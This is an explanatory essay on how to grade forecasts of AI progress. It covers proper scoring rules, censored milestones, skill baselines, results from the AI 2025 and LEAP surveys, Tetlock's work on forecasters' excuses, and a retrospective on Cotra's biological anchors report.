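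The invented forecast from April 2025 had its mode in 2027, a later median and a still later mean. Its author would have to name a different date depending on whether the scoring rule called for the mode, the median or the mean. A grader who measured how far the actual date fell from 2027 would penalise the author for having been asked for the mode.

### One outcome, three verdicts

Now let the event happen in 2028. Both forecasters gave that year 0.20, so both have a logarithmic score of ln 0.20, or −1.61.

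Under the Brier score, A's penalty is 0.70² + 0.80² + 0.05² + 0.03² + 0.02² = 1.13, and B's is 0.80² + 4 × 0.20² = 0.80.

For the ranked score, A's running totals are 0.70, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98, and the outcome's running totals are 0, 1, 1 and 1. Both totals are always 1 after the last period, so that period adds no penalty. A's penalty is 0.70² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.02² = 0.50. B's running totals are 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80, so its penalty is 0.20² + 0.60² + 0.40² + 0.20² = 0.60.

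| Score | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (higher is better) | −1.61 | −1.61 | Tie |
| Brier (lower is better) | 1.13 | 0.80 | B |
| Ranked probability (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.60 | A |

The rules disagree because they treat A's misplaced 70% differently. The logarithmic score ignores it. The Brier score penalises A for putting so much probability on one wrong year, whichever year it is. Only the ranked score accounts for 2027 being next to 2028. If A had put 0.70 on "later" and 0.02 on 2027, the logarithmic and Brier scores would not change, but the ranked penalty would more than triple, to 1.63.

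Statisticians have argued over whether a near miss deserves credit. Gneiting and Raftery quote José Bernardo, who held in 1979 that only the probability given to a small interval around the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions. Atmospheric scientists disagreed and devised scores that take distance from the true value into account. They seem to have the better case for forecasts of when a technology will arrive. People mostly use these forecasts to plan their preparations, and someone who had prepared for 2027 would be ready if the technology arrived in 2028. But a near miss still counts as a miss in a bet on the exact year or a test of a theory that predicts one particular year.

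All three rules are proper, so a forecaster who knows the true probabilities scores best in the long run under any of them. But when a grader compares two imperfect forecasters on a single outcome, the winner can depend on the rule, so choosing the rule after 2028 can let the grader decide who wins.

The choice of periods can also change whether A or B wins. If the grader merges 2028, 2029 and 2030 into one period, A gave it 0.28 and B gave it 0.60, so B wins on the logarithmic score. If the grader merges 2027 and 2028 instead, A gave that period 0.90 and B gave it 0.40, so A wins. Both the scoring rule and the periods should be in writing before anyone knows the outcome.

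### Milestones that have not happened yet

Most forecasts about advanced AI come up for grading before the event has happened. At the end of 2027, a grader may know only that the milestone hasn't been reached yet. Statisticians call this kind of observation right-censored. It occurs often in medical studies, which can end while many of their patients are still alive.

The logarithmic score extends easily to events that haven't happened yet. The forecaster gets ln p as before if the event has happened, and otherwise gets the logarithm of the total probability left for later. A had left 0.30 and B 0.80, so at the end of 2027 B is well ahead, with ln 0.80 = −0.22 against A's ln 0.30 = −1.20. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) proves that a logarithmic score extended this way is strictly proper.

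When the event happens in 2028, A catches up. A had put two-thirds of its remaining probability on 2028 (0.20 out of 0.30), but B had put only a quarter there (0.20 out of 0.80). For the second year A gets ln 0.667 = −0.41 and B gets ln 0.25 = −1.39, which brings both totals to −1.61. A grade given at the end of 2027 would have been correct for that date but would have given little indication of how the two would stand a year later. The swing is larger under the ranked score, where A trails by 0.49 to 0.04 at the end of 2027 but finishes ahead.

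Grading only the milestones that have already happened, to avoid censoring, can favor forecasters who predict dates that are too early. Taggart and colleagues at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology showed this in a simulation. They generated failure times for 10,000 products and simulated several forecasters, two of whom knew most of what determined each failure. One used that information correctly, while the other expected the remaining wait to be, on average, half as long as it really was. After four months, 21% of the products had failed. On those products alone, the forecaster who predicted failures too early had the better average CRPS, 0.24 months against 0.32. When they scored every product over the first six months, counting those still working as "not yet", the well-calibrated forecaster had the better score, 0.23 against 0.28.

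Someone who grades AI forecasts only on the milestones AI has already reached makes the same mistake, which favours people who predicted early dates. Counting only the deadlines that passed without the event favours people who predicted late dates.

*Countdown Regression* (2018) proposed a CRPS for censored data and described it as proper, but later work found that it isn't. If the event has not happened by the cut-off, the rule penalises only the probability placed before the cut-off. Forecasters who allow for late dates are penalised for it when the event comes early, but get no credit for it when the event has not come by the cut-off. They can then expect to gain by moving their probability earlier. In the simulation, this rule too gave a better score to the forecaster who expected failures too soon.

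Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, avoid the problem by censoring the forecast in the same way as the outcome, then applying an ordinary proper score. At the end of 2027, this means adding A's probabilities for all later years into a single "not yet" probability of 0.30. The drawback is that the score doesn't depend on how A divided that 0.30 among the later years, so someone who gave 2027 the same 0.70 but put the other 0.30 on the 2060s would tie with A.

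Taggart and colleagues show that when forecasters give only a summary of their distribution, graders can fairly score a median or other percentile before every event has happened, but not a mean. This is another good reason to publish medians.

The method also depends on the cut-off being unrelated to how close the event is. A grader who decides to score everyone just after a disappointing product launch breaks this condition, so it is better to fix grading dates in advance. A deliberate slowdown can also break it. If companies stop work because their systems have become alarming, they may stop just before the milestone would have arrived, and treating the pause as an ordinary cut-off would give people who predicted late dates better scores than they deserve.

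### What one outcome can show

Forecasters are calibrated if their probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 20% of the events they call 20% likely come true. A single result can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. An outcome with a 20% chance should happen about one time in five, so its happening once does not show that A or B was miscalibrated.

A single result can shift the odds between two forecasters. If the event had come in 2027, it would have favoured A over B by 0.70 to 0.20, or 3.5 to 1. If it had come in 2029, it would have favoured B by 4 to 1. It came in 2028, to which both had given the same probability, so it gives no reason to trust either of them more than before. The logarithmic score measures exactly this shift in the odds, which is the best argument for using it to choose between forecasters.

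Testing calibration takes many questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 70% about ten independent events will see five or fewer of them happen about 15% of the time, so five out of ten is weak evidence of poor calibration. With 100 events, the chance of 50 or fewer is well under one in ten thousand. The milestones in a scenario are far from independent, so twenty of them may provide only as much evidence as a few independent events.

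A forecaster can also be calibrated without being informative. Someone who gives the long-run average every time will be calibrated but nearly useless. Three of Taggart and colleagues' simulated forecasters were perfectly calibrated but had different amounts of information about each product. Their average CRPS was 1.37 months for the one with the least information, 0.95 for the next and 0.50 for the one with the most.

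### Compared with what?

A score of 0.50 might be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow, where even a perfect record would not be impressive. A forecast is therefore usually compared with a simple reference forecast. If the score is a penalty whose best possible value is 0, the skill score is 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ reference's score). It is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that matches the reference and negative for one that does worse.

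B's even spread is a natural reference for judging someone who claims to know something about the date. A's skill relative to B is 1 − 0.503/0.600, or 0.16, on the ranked score and −0.42 on the Brier score.

Skill scores are useful for reporting results but make poor incentives, because they are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, as Gneiting and Raftery note. The penalty for the reference forecast, B, depends on the outcome. B's ranked penalty would be 0.40 if the event came in 2029 and 1.20 if it came in 2027. Dividing by that penalty makes errors count three times as much if the event comes in 2029, so A would gain by overstating the probability of 2029. For the Brier skill score, the benefit of hedging this way fades as the number of independent forecasts grows.

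In weather forecasting, the reference is usually the local historical record. A technology nobody has built has no such record, so the grader has to use a different reference.

The easiest reference forecast to beat is no change, where a benchmark score stays the same or a milestone doesn't arrive before the deadline. Beating it takes little more than knowing that AI is improving. Trend extrapolation is a harder test. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast an Epoch Capabilities Index of 169 for the end of 2026. The top score at the time was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so extending the trend gave 169.5. Even if her forecast turns out to be very accurate, it can hardly show skill over the trend, because the two forecasts are nearly the same.

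Comparing a forecast with the median forecast of people who answered the same question at about the same time grades it against what was known then. This is the fairest comparison for deciding whether someone forecast better than others, but it can make a poor forecast look respectable when everyone was wrong in the same direction.

### How forecasters did on 2025

The AI 2025 survey makes such comparisons possible. At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most of the 421 respondents came through the site's newsletter and its posts on X, so the sample wasn't representative of any wider group. Epoch AI reports that 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and that half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human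 workers by 2030.

In the table below, the skill column compares the absolute error of the median forecast with the absolute error from assuming no change. The last column concerns the ranges that some respondents gave with their forecasts and believed had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | Skill against no change | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
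|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.73 | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 | 70% |
| OSWorld (basic computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 0.44 | 58% |
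| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | −6.9 | 73% |

The median respondent predicted benchmarks well, greatly underestimated revenue, and would have predicted public concern more accurately by assuming no change.

Some of these figures change substantially with the starting score, when people answered, or later revisions to the results. Shortly after the survey opened, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best reported score on SWE-bench Verified to 71.7%. If that score is used as the starting point, the skill of the median forecast falls from 0.73 to 0.23. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was about 30% below the final result among people who answered before the o3 announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered after. Forecasters are only comparable if they had the same information when they answered. Epoch AI also raised the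 OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, which doubled the median forecast's error.

The starting figure for revenue was out of date too. It used a number for OpenAI from August 2024, and the real total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents reasoned that revenue would double or triple, but it grew to about 4.8 times that total. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, so a better starting point would have helped but would still have left them more than $11 billion short.

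Across all seven questions, 702 of the 906 ranges (77%) contained the answer, close to the intended 80%. This is limited evidence of good calibration because forecasts on the same question can all miss together. For example, one surprising RE-Bench score could fall outside most of the 149 ranges predicted for it. There were effectively only seven tests, and the share of ranges containing the answer varied from 58% to 87% across them.

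Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models in each of four areas. The question on persuasion was void because OpenAI dropped the category. For the other three, the median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The yes-or-no Brier penalties are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are too few to show that the respondents lacked skill in this area, but these scores give no evidence that they had it.

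Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as well as those who expected them later. Their average scores were −0.014 and +0.059, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. The difference slightly favoured the later group, but if the two groups were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear 39% of the time. The results of 2025 therefore gave almost no reason to prefer one group's view of the following decade. As Epoch AI points out, people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about what high scores will lead to.

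Cotra came third in the survey. Reviewing her answers on Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had been too optimistic on nearly every benchmark and had predicted revenue of about $17 billion. Her revenue forecast did well against a reference forecast of no change, with a skill of 0.48. Its skill drops to 0.18 if the reference is triple the figure that the survey supplied, and to 0.07, barely an improvement, if the reference is the median respondent's forecast.

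### The 2026 time-horizon forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a larger and longer exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the industry, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", who have excellent records of forecasting world affairs. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year programme, so the same people can be graded repeatedly.

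The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, in which the panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon any AI system would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

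The question is about a record, so the figure can't fall unless METR revises its measurements. The public's median was therefore too low within three weeks. The experts' median could be exactly right only if the record rose by no more than 10% in the remaining seven months or so.

A horizon of 1.5 hours on 20 April would grow to about 3.4 hours by the end of December if it doubled every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2024. That is almost exactly the panel's forecast. At the more recent pace of doubling every four months, it would reach 6.4 hours. The panel's medians therefore implied a return to the slower pace, whether or not its members did this calculation.

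Their answers to another question support the same conclusion. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. If the horizon doubled every seven months from the Mythos Preview result, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

Cotra's own forecast for 2026, which concerned the longer 50% horizon, went somewhat beyond the trend. Her median was 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that the trend implied somewhat under 20 hours and that her software forecasts already felt "much too conservative".

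These forecasts may be hard to settle cleanly at the end of the year. On 20 November 2026, METR published a new assessment by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that are more open-ended and much longer than those in the original set. A horizon measured on the new tasks isn't quite the quantity the panel was predicting in April. The institute could report the score on both sets of tasks where METR's data allow it.

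The measurements themselves are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times moved by less than 10% however the calculation was done, but that the horizons were much less stable. If METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people were all off by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would put the Mythos Preview result anywhere from 1 hour 21 minutes to just over 7 hours. The difference between 3.4 and 3.5 hours is small compared with this uncertainty and should carry little weight.

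Doublings are a better measure of the panel's error than hours because horizons grow by doubling, though a median forecast can be scored fairly on either scale. If the record is 6.4 hours at the end of December, the panel's forecast will have been 0.9 of a doubling too low, which is nearly four months of progress at the faster rate.

### Lucky forecasters

When hundreds of people make predictions, some will do extremely well by chance. If all 421 respondents to the AI 2025 survey had answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, we would expect four or five to get at least nine right, and there would be about a one in three chance that somebody got all ten. That person's record would look extraordinary to anyone who didn't know about the other 420 respondents.

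The problem is worse in real forecasts because the questions are linked. In a year when AI improves faster than most people expected, forecasters who are generally optimistic about AI will do well on most questions at once, even if their reasons were bad.

A second test helps distinguish skilled forecasters from lucky ones. Suppose 1,000 people publish forecasts about AI and ten of them have real skill. Each skilled forecaster has a 50% chance of a striking success, and each of the others has a 2% chance. On average, five skilled forecasters and about twenty lucky ones will succeed, so a forecaster who has just become famous for a correct prediction has only a 20% chance of being skilled. If all the successful forecasters then answer a fresh set of questions, equally hard and unrelated to the first, about 86% of those who succeed again will be skilled.

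Superforecasters have passed a test of this kind. Most earned the title through their results in forecasting tournaments, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that they kept performing well over several years. But the questions they answered were about geopolitics, and many were probably largely unrelated. People who forecast AI milestones seldom get such an independent second test, because their predictions for successive years mostly rest on the same view of how fast AI is moving.

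## Telling a wrong date from a wrong trajectory

A score shows how far a forecast missed, but not why. If a milestone predicted for March 2027 has not arrived by June, the whole forecast may be running a few months late, or progress may be so much slower than predicted that the milestone is decades away. These possibilities call for very different revisions, but it may be impossible to tell them apart in June 2027.

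### Five errors and their signs

Suppose a forecaster expects AI's time horizon, now one hour, to double every four months. A year later it should be eight hours, but it measures four. At least three errors could produce that result. Growth may have started late, with the horizon staying at one hour for four months and then doubling every four months as forecast. The horizon may have grown more slowly, doubling every six months from the beginning. Or the forecaster may have had the wrong curve shape, and the horizon grew in a straight line, by three hours a year. The figures in brackets in the table show how many months each path lags behind the forecast.

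| Month | Forecast | Late start | Slower rate | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 8 hours | 4 (4 behind) | 4 (4 behind) | 4 (4 behind) |
| 24 | 64 hours | 32 (4 behind) | 16 (8 behind) | 7 (13 behind) |
| 36 | 512 hours | 256 (4 behind) | 64 (12 behind) | 10 (23 behind) |

The three paths give the same horizon after a year but diverge afterward. The horizon reaches 512 hours in month 40 with the late start, in month 54 with the slower rate, and after about 170 years on the straight line.

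The lag eventually distinguishes these cases. It stays constant after a late start, grows in proportion to the time elapsed if the rate is wrong, and grows faster than that on the straight line. The gap in hours is a poor guide because it widens in every case, even with the late start, where it goes from four hours to 256.

A forecast can also overestimate how fast the growth rate will rise. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected each doubling to take less time than the last, so a horizon that kept doubling every four months would fall further and further behind *AI 2027*.

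A constant lag may come from the measurements rather than the forecast. ErnestScribbler found that METR's horizons might all be off by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months of progress at the faster rate. An apparent lag of that size could therefore disappear if METR timed its tasks again.

Correcting a forecast's starting point can also change its rate. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a forecaster who had expected slower progress in 2026 than in 2025 came to expect faster progress. Part of the reasoning was that AI had turned out to be more useful for AI research than expected, which speeds up that research.

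Forecasters usually have to decide whether the date or the trajectory is wrong before the data can distinguish the two. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed back their median dates for a superhuman coder during 2025, then brought them forward in the first quarter of 2026.

If a milestone arrives before one that the scenario placed earlier, the order of events is wrong and no single delay will fit them all. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) calls Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario "frighteningly accurate", but chip export controls came years earlier than the scenario predicted, and the rise in AI propaganda it predicted did not happen. A change of order matters more when the earlier event was supposed to help cause the later one. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal a model shortly before the superhuman coder arrives,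 and the story could still hold if those two events were swapped. It would be more serious if a superhuman AI researcher arrived before the superhuman coder, because automated coding is supposed to help produce the researcher.

A forecast can get the date right and the mechanism wrong, so the grader also has to check whether the predicted cause came first, and in roughly the predicted amount. Suppose a forecaster expects a milestone in 2028 because companies will by then be training models with a hundred times more computation. If a better training method makes the milestone possible in 2028 with only five times more, the forecaster's explanation was wrong.

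### How a rate error grows

On an exponential trend, the wait for a milestone is the number of doublings needed multiplied by the time each one takes. Going from one-hour tasks to 167-hour tasks, about a month of full-time work, requires 7.4 doublings. That takes 30 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 52 months if it doubles every seven. Each month added to the doubling time delays the milestone by 7.4 months.

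The date is off by the same proportion as the rate, because doublings that take 75% longer make the whole wait 75% longer. But people see a difference of three months in the doubling time and nearly two years in the date, and the gap between the dates grows for more distant milestones. Tasks that take a working year are 11 doublings away, so the two rates give waits of 44 and 77 months, a gap of 33 months instead of 22.

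Misjudging the target can matter less. If the milestone required year-long tasks instead of month-long ones, the target would be twelve times higher, but at four months per doubling this would delay the forecast date by only 14 months.

One late milestone isn't enough to tell which of these errors the forecaster made. A 22-month delay could mean that the doubling time was seven months instead of four, that growth started 22 months late, or that the target was 45 times higher than the forecaster thought. The grader needs measurements taken between the start and the milestone to tell these errors apart.

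### The double penalty

Meteorologists ran into a version of this problem when their computer models became detailed enough to show individual storms. Suppose a model predicts a storm over a town between 3 and 4 p.m., and the storm comes between 5 and 6. A grader who checks each hour separately counts both a false alarm at 3 and a miss at 5, which meteorologists call the double penalty. A forecast of dry weather all day would get a better grade because it has only the miss, even though it would have been less useful to anyone planning a picnic. The same thing happens if the storm comes at the right hour but hits the next town.

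Grading milestones year by year can also penalize a near miss more than a larger error. If someone predicts a superhuman coder for 2027 and it arrives in 2028, the forecast is wrong for both years. A forecast that it would not arrive this decade is wrong only for 2028.

One remedy is neighbourhood verification, which doesn't require an exact match. The grader slides a window of several hours along the day and, at each position, calculates the fraction of the window that is stormy in the forecast (f) and in the observations (o). Nigel Roberts and Humphrey Lean of Britain's Met Office turned the comparison into a score in 2008: 1 − Σ(f − o)² / (Σf² + Σo²). It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 where the two never overlap. The storm that came two hours late scores 0 with a one-hour window, 0.33 with a three-hour window and 0.60 with a five-hour window. The grader widens the window until the score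 passes a threshold, often about 0.5, and reports the width. Here the forecast is useful to someone who needs to know the time of the storm within a five-hour window, but not the exact hour.

Object-based verification grades a rain forecast storm by storm. The grader smooths the forecast and radar maps, keeps the areas where rain exceeds some threshold, and matches each forecast storm with the observed storm most like it in location and form. The grader then compares the two storms' position, size, shape and intensity separately. Only unmatched storms count as misses or false alarms.

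To measure a timing error, the grader shifts the whole forecast earlier or later until it best fits the observations, then reports the size of the shift and the error that remains. For a flood forecast, this distinguishes a river that peaked six hours later than predicted from one that peaked at a different height than predicted.

Sliding the forecast in time is the method that carries over best to AI, provided that there are several measurements. In the table above, a four-month shift removes the whole error if the only problem is a late start. If the rate is wrong, the lag grows from four months to eight and then twelve, so even the best single shift, eight months, leaves errors of four months at the beginning and the end.

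The object-based method also works for scenarios, if the resolution criteria specify in advance which real events can be paired with which predictions. A grader could pair the theft of model weights in *AI 2027* with a real theft, then judge the date, the culprit and the importance of the stolen model separately. Without such criteria, a grader who wants to find a match can pair the prediction with almost any break-in at an AI company.

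Neighbourhood verification adds little here, because a milestone happens only once and its delay is already a single number. A wide enough window would count any forecast as right. The ranked probability score gives credit for being close, and the grader doesn't have to choose a window.

All three remedies need an observed event to compare with the forecast. Meteorologists grade a storm forecast after the storm has passed, but technology forecasters tend to say they got the timing wrong when the event has not yet happened.

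### "Just off on timing"

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock analysed two decades of predictions by nearly 300 political experts. He told Knowledge at Wharton that events the experts were 90% confident about happened about 70% of the time. The book catalogues the experts' explanations for their failed forecasts, and a summary by the investment research site CXO Advisory names three of them: the forecast was off on timing, it was a close call, or the expert had bad luck.

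To test whether these were excuses, Tetlock asked the experts beforehand how probable an outcome would be if their own view of the situation was right, and how probable it would be if a rival view was right. He could then use Bayes' rule to calculate how much the result should change their confidence. Suppose an expert is 70% sure of a theory under which an event has an 80% chance of happening by a deadline, and the chance is 20% under the rival theory. If the deadline passes without the event, the expert's confidence should fall to 0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8), or 37%, but an expert who blames bad timing stays near 70%.

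Tetlock found that experts whose predictions had failed revised their beliefs much less than their earlier answers required. They also accepted luck and timing as explanations more readily than experts whose predictions had come true, although both can help a forecaster as easily as hurt one. Experts who had been right seldom said they had almost been wrong.

Tetlock (2007), in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, traced his interest in forecasting to the 1980s, when liberal advisers were sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot and conservatives were sure that the Soviet Union was permanent. After Mikhail Gorbachev rose to power and the Soviet Union later collapsed, both sides explained away their mistakes. Tetlock called this outcome-irrelevant learning, meaning that people don't correct their views whatever the outcome.

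A forecaster can be right about everything except the date. Tetlock recalculated his scores to give partial credit to experts who defended their misses this way, and the gap between his better and worse forecasters narrowed but did not close. Even when the defence is true, an expert who gave the event an 80% chance of happening by the deadline was overconfident about the date if their theory left plenty of room for delay.

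### When the defence is fair

Bad timing is a more believable explanation for a missed date if the forecaster named intermediate signs in advance and they have been appearing. For example, if someone predicted a superhuman coder by March 2027 and also predicted the time horizons that would precede it, a grader can compare those time horizons with the ones observed. If the forecaster named only the final event, they can keep saying it is late indefinitely, because there are no intermediate predictions to test that claim against.

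A single correction should also fit several indicators. Suppose three milestones were due in months 12, 18 and 24. If they arrive in months 16, 22 and 28, each is four months late, and it is reasonable to expect the same delay for the next one. If they arrive in months 18, 27 and 36, each took 1.5 times as long as predicted, and a corrected rate explains all three. Lifland and Kokotajlo express this kind of correction as a pace multiplier. If one is a month late, another is two years late and the last never arrives, each would need a separate explanation. A single late milestone can't test whether a correction holds, because some delay will always fit it.

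The forecaster should then name a new date after which he or she will concede, based on the delay measured so far. If everything so far has been four months late, a forecaster who asks for another five years is changing the forecast. The forecaster also has to concede if the new date passes and the predicted event has not happened. Ehrlich postponed his predicted famines by a decade and still did not concede when that decade ended.

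### The biological anchors

The best-documented case in AI is a forecast that now looks too late. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. She first estimated how much computation the training would need, using several biological comparisons, or anchors, such as the computing power of a human brain and all the computation done by animal brains during evolution. Her forecast date is when effective compute, which is the computation available for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, reaches that amount.

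Ajeya Cotra's best-guess median in her Bio Anchors report was 2050. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* records that her conservative assumptions gave 2090 and her aggressive ones 2040. In the retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, Alexander (2026) notes that people in the field now mostly expect human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Events have not yet refuted the 2050 date, but they have already tested several of the numbers used to calculate it.

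Alexander compares those numbers with Epoch AI's measurements, treating Cotra's forecast together with a 2023 extension by the researcher Tom Davidson. They expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Spending and the price of computation were both close to the forecast, although neither Cotra nor Davidson allowed for companies lengthening their training runs. They expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. On a logarithmic scale, that difference accounts for roughly three-quarters of the error in effective compute growth.

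An error in a growth rate compounds. Algorithms improved 3-fold a year instead of the estimated 1.3-fold, so the estimate was off by a factor of 2.3 after one year and would be off by a factor of more than 4,000 after ten. Alexander puts the total distance from the systems of 2020 at about twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and under 12 at 10.7-fold. This simple division ignores much of the model, but it shows why the growth rate mattered more than the anchors that many critics attacked. Getting the required computation wrong by a factor of ten would shift the date by less than two years at either rate.

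Cotra had based her figure for algorithmic progress mainly on one study, which compared image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019. The computation needed to match the best system of 2012 halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of roughly 70% a year. She used a lower rate for transformative AI because she expected progress to be slower when nobody could optimise directly for a system that did not exist yet. Later research found that apparent progress varies about tenfold with task difficulty, and matching a 2012 system had become an easy task.

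Alexander concludes that the structure was sound and that one bad parameter was enough to ruin the result, citing a recalculation of Davidson's model that gives 2030. But that recalculation, *The Takeoff Speeds Model Predicts We May Be Entering Crunch Time* (Crox, 2025), changed two things. First, Crox raised the growth of effective compute from 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold, which alone moved the date at which AI could automate the whole economy from about 2040 to late 2034. Second, Crox assumed that AI had already come further, with the systems of late 2024 able to automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. This cut the effective compute needed for full automation by almost four orders of magnitude and on its own moved the date to 2032. Together, the two changes gave late 2028, and the average over Crox's scenarios was 2030.

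So the original got both the rate and the distance to the target wrong, and the correction to the distance depends on a figure that Crox admits is hard to ground in data. The 2030 date is also a prediction. It agrees with what many forecasters now expect, but they could be wrong too.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that the method itself failed. Multiplying rough guesses works when each is off by about a factor of two, because some of the errors cancel, but not when one of the guesses has nothing to do with reality. The post's example is the evolution anchor, where over 90% of the computation comes from nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems tell us little about how much computation it takes to build a mind. Alexander had answered that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. The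 post replies that if an economist's forecast gave some probability to the Second Coming and some to the arrival of generous aliens, nobody would trust the rest of it, even if those two cancelled out.

Alexander's answer works for the median but not for the probabilities around it. The report put the chance of a date as early as today's typical forecast below 10%. In an earlier review, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research attributed this partly to Cotra entering important quantities, including algorithmic efficiency, as single values instead of ranges. If she had used ranges, the model would have given more weight to early dates, and a formal analysis might have shown how much the forecast depended on the number she had studied least.

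Another possibility is that the conclusion came before the estimates. A commenter under the *Contra* post suggests that an institution can easily get a long, sincere report whose answer doesn't shock it. If that happened here, a higher figure for algorithms might only have led to a lower figure somewhere else. Cotra's downward adjustment fits this suspicion but explains little of the error. With the unadjusted image-recognition rate, the simple calculation would have given about 18 years instead of 22, still far from 12.

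*Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) gets a mixed result on the tests for a timing defence. It named intermediate signs, with numbers, and several came true. When Cotra posted the report, she wrote that she had concentrated on the structure and that the particular estimates were "very much in flux". In the report itself, she said algorithmic progress was the component she had spent the least time on. These admissions count for more because she made them before the miss.

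No single shift in time fits all the indicators. Spending and prices were close to their forecasts, while algorithmic progress was far ahead of its forecast, so moving every date earlier would make the accurate parts wrong. Someone defending the forecast can fairly say that it got a parameter wrong, but not that its timing was off.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her forecast for transformative AI earlier, to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her reasons included a lower bar for what counts as transformative and surprisingly fast progress. These new dates don't indicate what would persuade her to abandon the forecast's underlying structure. Crox's conservative scenario, in which full automation arrives in 2035, suggests a limit. If effective compute keeps growing about tenfold a year until then and AI still can't do most economic work, it will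 no longer be credible to claim that only a parameter was wrong.

### Early for another reason

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought Cotra's whole method was flawed, expected advanced AI to come sooner. One of his reasons was that if existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably invent better ones first. Alexander judges that no new paradigm had appeared by early 2026, and that existing methods improved faster than Cotra had predicted. He still gives Yudkowsky credit because he reads the argument as a claim that AI would arrive before 2050, whether through existing methods or new ones.

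A claim of that form can be probable even if neither route is. If each has a 40% chance of succeeding by 2050 and they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. This is a legitimate reason to expect an early date, but the forecaster must have stated both routes beforehand. Otherwise, a grader can justify almost any lucky date by adding the route that succeeded.

The *Contra* post argues that Yudkowsky deserves more credit than Alexander gives him. It argues that AI sped up largely because companies found that models give better answers if they do more computation while answering, a technique called test-time compute. It estimates that GPT-5 used no more than about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the last. According to the post, Yudkowsky had predicted this kind of development and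 Cotra's model had left it out. A commenter replies that the technique delivered about two years of progress almost free but soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, so it changes the long-run trend little.

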